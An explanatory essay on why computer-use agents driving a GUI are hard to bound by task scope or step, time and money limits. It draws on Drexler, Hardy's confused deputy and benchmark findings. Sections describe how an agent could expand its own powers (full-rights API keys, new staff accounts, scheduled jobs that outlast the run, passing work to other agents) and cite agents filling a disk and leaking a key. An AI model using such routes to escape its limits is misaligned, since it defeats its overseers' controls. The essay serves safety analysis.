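# Computer use through graphical interfaces as an effectively unbounded action space

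## Bounded AI services and agents that operate a screen

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out a task by operating software much as a person does. It receives a picture of the screen and sends back clicks, scrolls and keystrokes. Because it uses the graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons, menus and text fields designed for human users, it can work in a program that nobody has adapted for it. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American AI companies, both sell such agents. By late 2026 the best agents could finish some office jobs that take a skilled person more than an hour.

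AI safety researchers have long asked what would stop a very capable system from doing things that nobody wanted. One answer is to give it a small task and limited means of carrying it out. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, developed that answer at book length in 2019, before any of today's computer-use agents existed. These agents are hard to limit this way because, even when the task is small, the interface gives them access to nearly everything the user's account can do.

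### Services instead of minds

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected to the common picture of superintelligent AI as something like a mind, a single agent that ranks outcomes by their value and acts to bring about the best one. Drexler preferred to start from what developers build and customers use, which is systems that provide services by performing tasks. A translation service, for example, takes in text and returns text, and it could become far better than any human translator while still doing nothing but translation. A large enough collection of services, including the service of developing new services, could cover every task people might want from a general superintelligence. Drexler called this comprehensive AI services, which includes agents as one kind of product among many.

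A bounded service delivers a bounded result for a task, with bounded resources, in bounded time. A system can break any one of these limits while staying within the others. The scope of the task determines what counts as success, so effects in another city or ten years from now don't count toward a translation service's success. Resources are what the system consumes, such as computing, memory and money. Time is the deadline for the result, which differs from the time horizon of the objective, since a system could run for ten seconds in pursuit of an effect ten years away. Drexler adds a limit on information, which developers apply by choosing what goes into the system.

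Drexler expected such limits to hold partly because of optimisation, the process by which developers adjust a system until it scores well on some measure. He argued that optimising a system for a bounded task tends to narrow its abilities, contrary to the common worry that more optimisation means more capability and therefore more risk. Engineers who tune a race car for speed end up with a car that is useless as a bus. Similarly, an efficient translation system will not plan a route for a vehicle, because the ability to plan routes would use computing power without improving translation, so optimising for efficiency removes it.

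The argument has conditions, and a formula makes them easier to see (the notation is not Drexler's). Suppose developers select the system that maximises

$$V = B - \lambda C - \mu E$$

where *B* is the benefit of the task's bounded result, *C* is the resources the system consumes, *E* is its unintended effects on people, and λ and μ are the weights on those two costs. Remote and long-term effects add nothing to *B*, so optimisation does not push towards them. If λ is above zero, every bit of off-task modelling or planning lowers the score. Drexler noted that developers can set this weight to shape the system and need not copy the market price of computing. A perverse plan, one that reaches the goal through some unexpected and harmful mechanism, takes planning too, and that planning may cost more than the system can spare. Well-optimised components, in Drexler's phrase, "will have no spare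 time to daydream about world domination."

If μ is above zero, harder optimisation reduces side effects. If μ is zero, a harmful side effect that uses no extra computing leaves *V* unchanged, so the resource term alone is not enough to prevent such effects. The argument also assumes that somebody has optimised the system for the bounded task, which is not obviously true of a general-purpose model operating a desktop.

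Drexler's other reason applies however developers trained the system. Modern neural networks are opaque, since nobody can tell from their numbers how they reach a result, but people can know what information went into them. A system cannot perform a task that requires information it lacks. For example, even a system that is good at inference cannot produce a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that contains no language. The same limit applies to a chain of cooperating components, because a component cannot pass on information it never had, even if the components communicate in a private code. Digital memory also lets developers separate doing a task from learning, so that a system finishes a job and keeps nothing from it.

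Competitive systems must deliver results in bounded time with bounded resources, and Drexler expected that pressure to squeeze out off-task activity. He allowed that a system might perform unknown tasks, but said those tasks will not be "both costly and irrelevant to external objectives." This doesn't rule out irrelevant acts that use few resources.

Drexler lists these control measures without promising that any one of them will be necessary or sufficient. He also says that systems that act flexibly in the physical world or in "the world of human information" carry special risks because they engage with the world directly. Computer-use agents are systems of this kind.

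### One pass through the loop

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers, gives an example in which a user asks for a picture of a cat, saved to the desktop. The developer's program, called a harness, sends this request to the model and declares that a screen, mouse and keyboard are available. The model requests a screenshot, and the harness takes one and returns the image. Based on the image, the model outputs a line of text about opening the web browser and two instructions: a left click at the point 512 pixels across and 742 down, and a request for a new screenshot. The harness performs the click, captures the changed screen and sends it back, which completes one pass. The model has no direct connection to the machine and only outputs descriptions of actions for the harness to carry out.

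A single pass can also hold several actions, such as clicking the search field, typing "pictures of cats", and taking a screenshot. The harness runs them in order and stops at the first failure, because typed text goes wherever the preceding click put the cursor. The same keystrokes can be a web search in one window and a message to a colleague in another, so nobody can tell what an action does without knowing what was on the screen.

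OpenAI's *Computer use* describes a nearly identical design with nine action types: click, double-click, scroll, type, wait, key press, drag, move and screenshot. The loop repeats until the model stops returning actions, so the model's output determines how long a run lasts unless the developer imposes a limit.

An agent may instead work through an application programming interface (API), which is a set of functions that one program offers to others, each with a name and a fixed form of input. A shop's API might have one function that looks up an order and another that cancels it. An agent with only the look-up function may misread an order, but it cannot cancel one. Checking that one function is enough to find the worst the agent could do to the shop's orders.

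Such lists can be long. Toolathlon, a benchmark included in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, offers agents more than 600 tools across 32 applications. That is a lot to audit, but every tool has a name, and an operator can remove it or log each call to it. Drexler illustrated this sort of monitoring with a system that organises food production. Calls to services for preparing and delivering food would be expected, but a call to a service for synthesising neurotoxins might trigger a warning. The coordinates of a click, such as (512, 742), don't identify its purpose in the way a service's name does.

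*'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) explained that a computer-use model spares developers from building a dedicated API integration for every application. Anthropic and OpenAI also let their models use more than clicks and keystrokes. Anthropic's sample request includes a text editor and a command line, and OpenAI offers a mode in which the model writes short scripts to drive the browser. Agents sold in 2026 usually combine functions with GUI control, using the GUI when no suitable function exists.

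### From a 2024 beta to the products of late 2026

Anthropic opened computer use to developers as a public beta in October 2024. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that worked in a web browser. It ran on the Computer-Using Agent, which *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats as a sign of the shift from evaluating text to evaluating pixel-level control of the interface.

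Both companies have since moved the technology out of preview. Anthropic's current toolset, dated 1 August 2026 in its version name, needs no beta flag on its main platform, and OpenAI has deprecated its preview tool in favour of a general one. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with computer use as a main selling point, describing it in launch materials as "the world's best computer use model." Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reported that OpenAI made both immediately available in ChatGPT Work, its coding tool Codex and its developer API.

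### How capable the agents are

The standard test has been OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on a real desktop operating system inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs as a program on another computer). *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes the procedure. The agent receives an instruction and screenshots, and issues mouse and keyboard actions. The run ends when the task is complete, something crashes or the agent reaches a fixed step limit. A script then checks the final state of the machine. A pass therefore shows that the agent completed the task, but it is poor evidence about what else the agent did along the way.

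GReverse's *How Claude's Computer Use Accuracy Soared from 15% to 72.5%* (2026) reports that Claude's score on OSWorld rose from 14.9% in 2024 to 72.5% by early 2026. The tracking site gentic.news lists a human baseline of 72.4% on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the same tasks. Agents have exceeded that baseline. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official table from August, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%, with at most 100 steps per task, and the leading system at 90.2%.

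These tasks are short, however, and the median one takes a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) replaced them with 108 longer workflows whose median is about 1.6 hours of human work. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by following a tutorial in a PDF, using an old reimbursement portal, extracting the right amount from messy receipts, tracing the order through a mailbox and a bank account, recovering employee details from an earlier report, reacting to a new email that changes the task halfway through, and asking the user about an inconsistency before submitting. This is about as narrow as office work gets, but it still requires access to a mailbox and a bank account, which is a reason to doubt that a narrow task comes with narrow access.

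OSWorld 2.0 tasks have about 27 checkpoints each on average, and agents receive two scores. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint the agent satisfies, and the strict score counts only tasks in which the agent satisfies every checkpoint. In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 54.8% partial and 20.6% strict. By September Anthropic reported 77.9% partial and 41.7% strict for Claude Fable 5.1, averaged over five runs with a cap of 500 steps per task. The two results are not exactly comparable, because the benchmark's tasks had changed in between and Anthropic had made further repairs to task setup and grading.

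Results for Claude Opus 5, which several groups have tested, give some idea of how much such details matter. Anthropic obtained 75.4% partial and 39.6% strict. The leaderboard site Steel lists a run by Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark, with 68.3% and 31.4%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 70.2% partial for Opus 5 and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the subset of tasks that work without internet access and without Anthropic's modifications. Because the partial scores for Opus 5 alone differ by up to about seven points, the order of the leading models is not settled, but the rise since June is much too large to be an artefact of grading.

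This test has no single human pass rate comparable to the older test's 72.4%. Two people completed each task from end to end before XLANG Lab accepted it, and the lab removed infeasible tasks, so a reasonable human standard is roughly that a careful person can complete every task, given an hour or two. The agents' strict score of 41.7% is well below that standard, but they are quick. GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations.

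XLANG Lab found that the agents of June 2026 dropped constraints the user had stated, missed information that arrived mid-task, and guessed when they should have asked. They rarely had trouble clicking or typing, and they spent under 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes. In practice, a task is narrow mostly because of the constraints the user states, so dropping them affects safety as well as usefulness. Later models score much higher and presumably make fewer of these errors.

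Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced the models behind the September scores. Agents' Last Exam provides more recent evidence, with more than a thousand professional tasks in which agents operate real software through a GUI and a command line. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on it. Rojas reported that OpenAI puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.2 points above its predecessor, at less than a third of the cost.

Suppose a company gives one of these agents the expense claim, with a limit of 500 steps, an hour and a few dollars of computing. The task is narrow, and the resources and time are bounded, much as Drexler's model requires. But the agent can also use a mouse and keyboard to operate a signed-in mailbox and a signed-in bank account. Do a narrow task and a resource limit still bound what it can do?

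## How mouse and keyboard actions reach most of what a computer can do

The agent with the expense claim has few kinds of action available. Anthropic's current toolset contains 17 primitive actions, meaning basic inputs such as one click or one key press. Ten control the mouse: left, right, middle, double and triple clicks, dragging, moving without clicking, pressing the left button, releasing it, and scrolling. Three control the keyboard: typing a string of text, pressing a key or a combination such as Ctrl+S, and holding a key down. The other four only let the agent look or wait.

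Other tools have similar lists of actions. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had their agents write short Python scripts that call pyautogui, a library for clicking, dragging, scrolling and typing. In *VISUALSKILL*, Jiang, An and colleagues (2026) used a tool with only eleven actions, two of which just report the screen and the cursor position. Their agent could use it to operate an office suite, an image editor, a mapping program and animation software, though not always well.

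A developer can switch off any of Anthropic's 17 actions, but this is a poor way to limit an agent. Removing the right click, unlike removing a shop's cancel function, doesn't block any particular task, since most programs offer the same commands through a menu or a keyboard shortcut. Anthropic's guide includes sample code for checking that a requested action is safe and valid. For a left click, the code tests whether the coordinates fall inside the screen, and coordinates alone allow few other checks.

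Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle small refunds. A customer whose lamp arrived with a cracked shade should get 30 dollars back on a 900-dollar order. The shop could give the agent a single function that takes an order number and an amount, and have its server reject any amount above 50 dollars. Or it could give the agent the same narrow task but sign it in to the admin console, the web pages where the shop's staff manage everything, to make the refund there.

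### Counting clicks and refunds

One way to compare the two is to count what the agent could do. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* gives the size of a screenshot from a 16-inch MacBook Pro, after shrinking, as 1372 by 887 pixels. The number of places to click is therefore

$$1372 \times 887 = 1{,}216{,}964$$

and the number of different sequences of ten clicks is

$$1{,}216{,}964^{10} \approx 7 \times 10^{60}$$

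Most of these sequences are duplicates in practice, because a click does the same thing wherever it lands on a button. If every screen along the way has 50 distinct controls, ten clicks give 50¹⁰ sequences, or about 10¹⁷. Typing raises the number again, because the agent can enter a whole string in one action, and a string of 100 characters has about 6 × 10¹⁹⁷ possible values if each character is one of the 95 that an English keyboard can print. But most of those strings are also duplicates when typed into a search box, because the search returns no results.

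The refund function also has a large action space. If the shop has 10,000 orders open to refund and the function accepts any whole number of cents up to 50 dollars, there are 5,000 possible amounts for each order and 50 million distinct calls. Ten calls give about 10⁷⁷ possible sequences, far more than ten clicks on raw pixels. Yet ten calls can at worst pay 500 dollars to the wrong people. A console page with 50 controls offers a million times fewer choices at each step, but one of those controls might refund the full 900 dollars.

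Chess has around 10¹²⁰ possible games by a common estimate, but none of them has any effect outside the board. A panel with a single button, on the other hand, can be dangerous if the button is connected to something important. The number of possibilities is therefore a very poor guide to safety.

What matters is the set of reachable effects: all the changes in the world that some sequence of available actions could bring about from the starting state. In symbols,

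$$R(s_0) = \{\, e : \text{some sequence } a_1, \dots, a_n \text{ from } s_0 \text{ brings about } e \,\}$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and each $a_i$ is a primitive action. The starting state includes the installed programs, the signed-in accounts, the network connection and the permissions of the user's account. Give Anthropic's 17 actions to an agent on an offline machine locked to a chess program, and $R$ contains chess positions and little else. The same 17 actions in the shop owner's browser reach the shop's money, its customers' addresses and its prices.

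People who call a computer-use agent's action space unbounded may mean that it contains a great many action sequences, that nobody can list the reachable effects in advance, or that the agent can expand what it can do while it works. The first is true and mostly harmless, and the number of sequences is finite for any run with limits on its length and on the text typed. The other two are the serious problems for a bounded service.

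### Effects that nobody can list in advance

An engineer can find everything the refund function can do by reading its code. Doing the same for the console requires knowing every page of the console, every page those pages lead to, and what each control does for this account. The console has pages for prices, discount codes, staff accounts, customer records and the bank account that receives the shop's takings. It also links to the payment company and to the service that sends the shop's emails. The companies behind these pages can redesign them at any time.

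Listing everything software can do is difficult in practice more than in theory. Software has a definite set of features at any given moment, and someone could write them all down for a small program that never changes. For ordinary software, the attempt fails surprisingly early. Jiang and colleagues built guides for their agent from the programs' official manuals, then sent other agents to explore the live programs and record what the manuals had missed. One explorer took twelve screenshots to cover a single tab of a font dialog in LibreOffice Writer, a free word processor. It found that choosing "Subscript" also lowers the text by 8%, shrinks it to 58% of its size and ticks a box marked "Automatic", none of which appeared in the manual's picture of the dialog.

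With guides made from the manuals alone, the agent scored an average of 0.363 across eight groups of tasks. Adding what the explorers found raised the average to 0.456. Some of the gain may come from presenting the same facts more clearly, but some probably comes from filling gaps in the manuals. A mistake about subscript is harmless, but settings in an admin console also change other settings, and the side effect there might be an email to every customer.

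Even on a known screen, the effect of a click depends on small differences in position and timing. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, an agent looking for the Save button clicked the dialog's title bar instead, and the word processor closed. In their survey *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a short delay can also cause an error, because the screen may change after the agent looks at it but before it acts. In the shop, a new order could arrive and push the list down one row, so that the click meant for the lamp order opens a different customer's order.

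An action in one program can also affect another. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* warns that clicking a link in an email program may open Chrome even if the user has never let the agent use Chrome. A list of the email program's own features would not include whatever the link opens.

The developers intended this openness. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the system as "a universal interface" to the digital world. InfoQ's coverage of the release (2025) included the explanation that such an interface expands the action space to any software made for people, including the "long tail" of uses that other AI systems couldn't reach.

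### Terminals, scripts and new accounts

Using only clicks and typing, the agent can also expand what it can do while it works. If the shop's console has a page that issues keys for the shop's API, as many real ones do, the agent can create a key with full rights and then call functions that nobody gave it. It could also install an add-on, create a second staff account, or raise the maximum refund that staff may make, if the console has a setting for it.

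This often happens on permission screens. *Visual Authority Drift* (2026) studies agents that must choose, in the middle of a task, how much access to grant. It defines the minimum choice as the narrowest set of permissions that is enough for the task, and counts anything wider as over-authorisation even if the task succeeds. Refusing access that the task needs is also an error. If a screen has several groups of permissions, the agent must pick the minimum in every group. A test that checks only whether the agent finished the job will miss over-authorisation. For example, an agent that connects a shop's accounting software and clicks "full access" instead of "read orders" gets the accounts done, but leaves behind a connection with far more access than the job required.

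The range of things an agent can do grows most when it can use a program that runs code, such as a terminal, a window in which a person types commands for the operating system. The agent opens the terminal with a click or a shortcut, types a line of text and presses Enter. Before that, it could use only the features that programmers had built into the installed applications, a large but fixed collection. A programming language can express any procedure, so the agent can now write features that nobody has built, such as a script that goes through every message in a mail folder, picks out the order numbers and updates each order. The effects it can produce then include those of any program that its account can run.

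A single program that can run arbitrary code, such as a terminal, is enough to make the whole interface general, even if the other programs are limited, because the agent can switch to it from anywhere. Removing the terminal may still leave the agent with ways to run code, since many code editors include a terminal, many spreadsheets run macros, and most desktop browsers have a JavaScript console. Anthropic describes some code editors, as well as terminals, as "equivalent to shell access" in its approval prompts.

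Agents use these routes in ordinary work. Huang, Asch and colleagues (2026) found in *TClone* that agents call on automation tools that people do not use directly, such as Python scripts and xdotool, a Linux program that generates mouse and keyboard input. They probably do this because a script is quicker, and nothing in the finding suggests that they were trying to escape. But a developer who watched a person do the task would get the wrong idea of what the agent will need.

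The harness can also leave little separation between mouse and keyboard actions and general code execution. Ding and colleagues' agents return executable Python in which the intended calls are clicks, key presses and pauses, but Python can do much more. Unless the harness checks the code before running it, only the agent's tendencies limit the output to mouse and keyboard commands.

A general interface still has limits. It lets a user run any program, but most effects that people worry about require more than computation.

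Credentials are the most obvious requirement. A script cannot empty a bank account it cannot sign in to, and the operating system normally stops ordinary users from overwriting system files. An agent with access only to the desktop cannot complete a payment that needs a code from the owner's phone. Anthropic tells developers whose agents need to log in to put the username and password in the prompt, so in a well-designed setup the developer decides which accounts the agent can enter. The developer has less control on a personal computer, where the browser may already have the passwords saved.

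What an agent can do also depends on whether the machine has a network connection. Without one, the agent can destroy the machine's files but can't send a message or move money.

Agents also need to know how to do things, and at present they often fail because they don't. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tasks, an agent used eight actions to apply a heading style that takes two clicks, because it didn't know that the small arrow beside the box opens a menu. It did this for three headings and ran out of steps before it could save the file. This kind of ignorance limits harmful actions as well as useful ones, but it isn't a reliable safeguard because it can be easy to fix. Here, a guide with two pictures of the menu was enough, and agents made that guide by clicking around in the program.

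Drexler's idea of limiting a system's information by choosing its inputs is also weak here. An agent can look up missing information during a task with a browser, or with a file manager if the information is on the disk. Developers still choose the initial inputs, but the agent's own actions then determine much of what it reads. Credentials and network access are firmer limits because someone other than the agent can withhold them.

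### A compiler that overwrote the bills

An agent in a shop owner's session can change any price and refund any order, as the owner can, even if its task needs only one refund. Security engineers use the term ambient authority for permissions that a program holds merely because it runs in a user's session. The program specifies what to act on, and the system checks which account the request comes from, but not the reason for it.

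*The Confused Deputy*, written in 1988 by the systems architect Norm Hardy, is the classic account of what goes wrong, and it concerns a much simpler program. It describes events at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers there could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into a runnable program, and name a file for its debugging notes. The company also wanted the compiler to collect statistics in a file in a system directory called SYSX, so the engineers gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory.

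The company kept its billing records in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging notes. The customer had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler open it for writing, and the company lost its billing information.

According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. It was supposed to write the statistics on the company's authority and the debugging notes on the customer's, but a request to open a file contained only a name. Barring the compiler from writing to SYSX would have blocked people who had legitimate reasons to send output there. Barring it from writing to the billing file would have left other sensitive files in the directory exposed, and somebody would have had to update the compiler whenever a new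 one appeared. The engineers added a command for switching between the two authorities, then found that some applications needed more than two. By the end, the rule for deciding whether a program could open a file had fourteen "and"s and "or"s in it.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a thing and carry permission to use it. The customer would have given the compiler a capability for the file meant to receive the notes, but could not have given it one for the billing file, because the customer had none.

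An agent could easily make the same mistake in the shop. A customer writes in about the cracked lamp and, by accident or not, gives the number of somebody else's order. The agent types the number into the console and refunds the order that comes up. As with the billing file, the agent has used the authority of the owner's session on something the customer named. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies Hardy's point to coding agents, which act on instructions from both the person who installed them and whatever outside document or tool description they last read.

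The capped refund function has the same flaw on a smaller scale, because it will refund any order whose number it receives. The shop could fix this by issuing a separate permission for each complaint, good for one refund of up to 30 dollars on that customer's lamp. A function can easily require such a permission as an input, but a click can't include one. The click's coordinates select a button and the browser's sign-in cookie provides the authority, and neither contains any information about the task.

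An agent can also cause an accident through its own error, without being misdirected like a confused deputy. For example, it might click "refund in full" when it meant to enter 30 dollars, having been given more authority than it needed. Ambient authority is the more basic problem because it makes both kinds of accident worse.

Every program that a person runs on a desktop gets that person's access, partly for administrative reasons. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares capabilities with access control lists, which record who may use each file or other resource. Somebody has to keep those lists up to date, which is manageable only if the names on them don't change much. People's accounts change slowly, while running programs come and go all day, so in practice these systems grant access to accounts. Miller and colleagues knew of no access control list system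 that treated each running program as a separate party.

Operating systems have become stricter since 2003, and a Mac now asks the user before a program can record the screen or control other programs. Much of this protection is lost with computer-use agents, because they need both permissions to work. Once the user grants them, the agent can act through other programs' windows. Even if only the mail program has access to the mail, an agent that can operate the mail program can get to the mail too.

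### What a desktop exposes and what a task uses

Huang and colleagues tried to measure how much more authority an agent inherits than its task needs. Their main project is a system that makes quick copies of a live desktop, so an agent can try something and discard the result. To motivate the system, they recorded what happened on a computer while an agent called Agent S3, and then a person, did the same tasks from OSWorld, the older desktop benchmark.

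The computer in the study held over 100,000 files and offered more than 400 kinds of system call. A system call is a program's request to the core of the operating system, for example to open a file, start another program or send data over the network. Both the person and the agent used roughly a quarter of the system calls in their tasks, which included browsing and coding, and touched orders of magnitude fewer files than the computer held.

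The result supports the claim that giving an agent a narrow task does not limit its access. The agent used only a small part of the machine because its task required no more, but it could have used the rest. Huang and colleagues conclude that giving agents access to the whole system is unnecessary and risky. They give the example of a browser or editor task, which rarely needs login keys, cloud credentials or private folders.

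The exact proportions deserve less weight. Access to only a quarter of the system calls is not a tight limit if, as is presumably the case, that quarter includes the ones for opening, writing and deleting files and for using the network, which browsing and coding need. With those few calls an agent could do most of the damage that people worry about. Counting files is similarly misleading, because a font counts as much as the file that keeps the browser signed in to a mailbox. The 100,000 files also exclude data on other people's servers, such as the shop's prices and customer records, and for many office tasks the agent's most important powers are over that data.

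Measuring what a task used is also easier than predicting what it will use. Huang and colleagues predict this from recordings of people using each application, which miss the scripts and tools that only agents use. Tasks such as installing software or changing system settings are even harder to predict because they need irregular access all over the machine, and Huang and colleagues leave them to a separate policy.

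### Database functions and locked screens

A good objection to all of this is that the GUI has nothing to do with it. Suppose the shop gives its agent a function called "run SQL", which executes a line of SQL, the standard language for databases. A function with a name and one input is supposed to be easy to audit, but with the owner's database login, one call could delete every order the shop has ever taken. The touchscreen by the shop's door where customers register returns is a GUI, but if it has only three buttons and no way out of the program, an agent operating it can do almost nothing.

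The objection is right about the type of interface. Chen and colleagues make a similar point when they write that two action spaces may look equally expressive "while exposing very different blast radii", meaning the extent of the damage if something goes wrong. They add that a shell command or an API call is often easier to audit than a click but usually carries more direct authority over files, networks and programs. A click can still be a high-risk action if it confirms something destructive. The shop's options look like this when sorted by what an agent could bring about:

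| What the shop gives the agent | Kind of interface | Worst effect within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Refund function capped at 50 dollars, ten calls | Function | 500 dollars in wrong refunds |
| "Run SQL" with a read-only login to one sales table | Function | Disclosure of that table |
| "Run SQL" with the owner's login | Function | Loss or falsification of all the shop's records |
| Returns touchscreen with three buttons | GUI | False return requests |
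| Console login that can only view orders | GUI | Disclosure of the orders |
| Console login with the owner's rights | GUI | Nearly anything the owner can do online |

Either kind of interface can allow serious harm or very little, depending on the login's permissions or the program's design. A shop can therefore make a GUI agent considerably safer by giving it an account with fewer permissions.

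An agent that works through a list of functions gains a power only when a developer writes a function for it. Even a broad function such as "run SQL" was added deliberately, and a reviewer who reads the list can see it and ask about it. A desktop session instead starts with everything the user has, and the developer has to find and remove whatever the task doesn't need. Oversights are harder to notice on the desktop, because an agent with an unneeded power still works, whereas an agent missing a function will probably fail at its task.

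Anthropic's products also keep screen control, "the broadest and slowest" method, for jobs that no narrower tool can do. This probably prevents a lot of trouble. It also means that screen control is used for programs where nobody has yet decided what an agent should be able to do, such as an old reimbursement portal or a console that has no API.

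## What limits on steps, time and money leave open

A shop that signs an agent in to its admin console can still limit how long the agent works there. Developers commonly set such limits in steps, clock time, money or tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes and that providers charge for. Drexler expected such limits to cut activity that a task doesn't need. The limits are easy to set because the developer's harness runs every pass of the agent's loop and can stop it.

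### What the limits count

Most benchmarks limit the number of steps an agent can take. CUA-World, one of the two benchmarks that Jiang and colleagues used, allows between 40 and 200 actions, depending on the task's difficulty. The other, OSExpert-Eval, gives the agent 15 minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* tested agents with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. In products, developers choose the limits.

A step can contain more than one action. When *OSWorld 2.0* let Claude Opus 4.8 send several actions in one step, the model averaged 482 tool calls in 103 steps. At that rate, a cap of 500 steps would allow about 2,300 calls.

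Some caps leave out whole kinds of action. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*, describe a harness built at Huawei with which Claude Opus 5 scored 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified. Their agent had a budget of 100 GUI actions per task. Clicking, typing, scrolling and opening windows count towards the 100, but looking at the screen, reading files and running shell commands (instructions typed to the operating system) do not. A run that starts ends at step

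$$T_{\text{end}} = \min\{\, t : a_t = \varnothing \ \text{ or } \ g_{t+1} \ge B \,\}$$

where $a_t = \varnothing$ means that the model answered without using a tool, $g_{t+1}$ is the number of GUI actions taken up to and including step $t$, and $B$ is 100. The formula has no term for shell commands, so under this rule alone an agent could run any number of them. One shell command can delete a thousand files, which makes this a serious omission if anybody takes the budget for a safety limit. Yu and colleagues use it to compare scores, following the leaderboard's convention for systems like theirs, and for that it works well enough.

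A limit on tokens per response can allow far more tokens in total than an agent uses. *OSWorld 2.0* capped most models at 16,000 output tokens per response, which would allow 8 million over 500 steps. Opus 4.8 used about 224,000 per task. Each task cost roughly $72 with Opus 4.8 and about $25 with GPT-5.5. If a company had allowed Opus 4.8 a few dollars for its expense claim, the money would probably have run out long before the agent finished.

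Limits on steps, time and money don't measure an agent's effects on anything outside itself. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, an agent saw that the computer had about 398 megabytes of disk space left and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, which filled the disk. A download like that can take a single step and very few tokens.

### Three things an agent can do in fifteen actions

Let $R(T)$ be the set of states of the world that the agent can reach in at most $T$ steps. If $h(s)$ is the harm in state $s$, the greatest harm within reach is

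$$H(T) = \max_{s \in R(T)} h(s)$$

If each step costs at most $c$ dollars of computing, the run costs at most $cT$ dollars, so halving $T$ halves the maximum cost. Halving $T$ can't raise $H(T)$, but it may leave it unchanged, because the worst states may be only a few steps away.

Suppose an agent is working on a Windows computer with a folder open in the file manager and a signed-in mail program in another window. The table shows how many actions the agent needs to produce each of three effects.

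| Effect | Actions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Rename one file | Click the file, press F2, type the new name, press Enter | 4 |
| Permanently delete a folder | Click the folder, press Shift+Delete, press Enter to confirm | 3 |
| Email a document to a wrong address | Click the mail window, click "New", type the address, click the paperclip, type the file's location, press Enter, click "Send", confirm that the subject is blank | 8 |

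The number of actions varies between programs but is always small. All three effects together take 15 actions, or 30 if the agent also takes a screenshot after each one. Both totals are below CUA-World's lowest cap of 40. Opus 4.8 cost about 15 cents per tool call on *OSWorld 2.0*, so the deletion would cost about 45 cents.

Deleting the folder takes fewer actions than renaming a file, because the agent doesn't have to type anything. It also takes three actions whether the folder contains one draft or ten years of accounts. A step cap would bound the damage if each step could do at most some fixed amount of harm $d$, since then

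$$H(T) \le dT$$

The shop's capped refund function satisfies this condition with $d$ equal to 50 dollars, so ten calls can lose at most 500 dollars. But the 50-dollar cap comes from a rule on the shop's server, and without that rule, allowing only ten calls would do very little to limit the possible loss. On an ordinary desktop, nobody can name a useful value of $d$.

A cap can also prevent a particular harm if the harm takes longer than the task. If the task needs $T_{\text{task}}$ steps and the shortest route to the harm takes $T_{\text{harm}}$, the developer needs a cap $T$ with

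$$T_{\text{task}} \le T < T_{\text{harm}}$$

A limit on steps can't prevent a three-step deletion when the task itself takes hundreds of steps, as tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* often do, though it might prevent an elaborate fraud that requires a false supplier, months of invoices and a forged approval.

### Effects that continue after the run

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. A sent message stays with its recipient. In another *OSWorld 2.0* task, an agent uploaded a project to GitLab, a code-sharing service, including a file that contained a secret API key. Deleting the file afterwards wouldn't be enough, because GitLab keeps earlier versions and anyone who had copied the key could use it until someone revoked it.

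Some effects start or continue after the run is over. In the shop's console, an agent could schedule an email to every customer for midnight, or create a discount code with no expiry date. On a desktop, it could set up a job that the operating system repeats every night. Setting up the job takes a handful of actions, and the repeats don't use any of the agent's budget.

A new staff account also remains after the run ends, and whoever has the password can keep using it. The agent can also hand work to other machines. If the shop rents servers online, the agent could start one that costs three dollars an hour. Over 30 days, that server would cost 2,160 dollars, charged to the shop's hosting account, where the agent's spending limit doesn't apply. The agent could also pass the rest of its job to another AI agent with its own budget.

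$H(T)$ is meaningful only if $h(s)$ includes the harm that will later follow from state $s$, even if the agent never acts again. A 15-minute limit restricts how long the agent can work but not how long its effects last.

### Fifty dollars on a card and fifty dollars of computing

If an agent pays with a prepaid card that holds 50 dollars and has no overdraft or automatic top-up, the loss on that card is at most 50 dollars. This holds however many times the agent clicks, and even if it misreads the price or buys the wrong lamp. The card's issuer enforces the limit on the payment itself and doesn't need to know anything about the agent.

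A 50-dollar computing budget limits the AI provider's bill but not the money an agent can move. An agent with that budget and a signed-in bank account could transfer 5,000 dollars in a few actions and have most of its budget left.

The card doesn't prevent other effects. An agent could still email the shop's customer list to a stranger, or sign the shop up for a service that sends invoices later. An owner who relies on limits like the card's needs one for every kind of serious effect and must think of each effect beforehand, which is hard when nobody can list everything the software can do. A step cap applies to everything the agent does, including things the owner never thought of, but it restricts them only weakly.

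### What a shorter run does achieve

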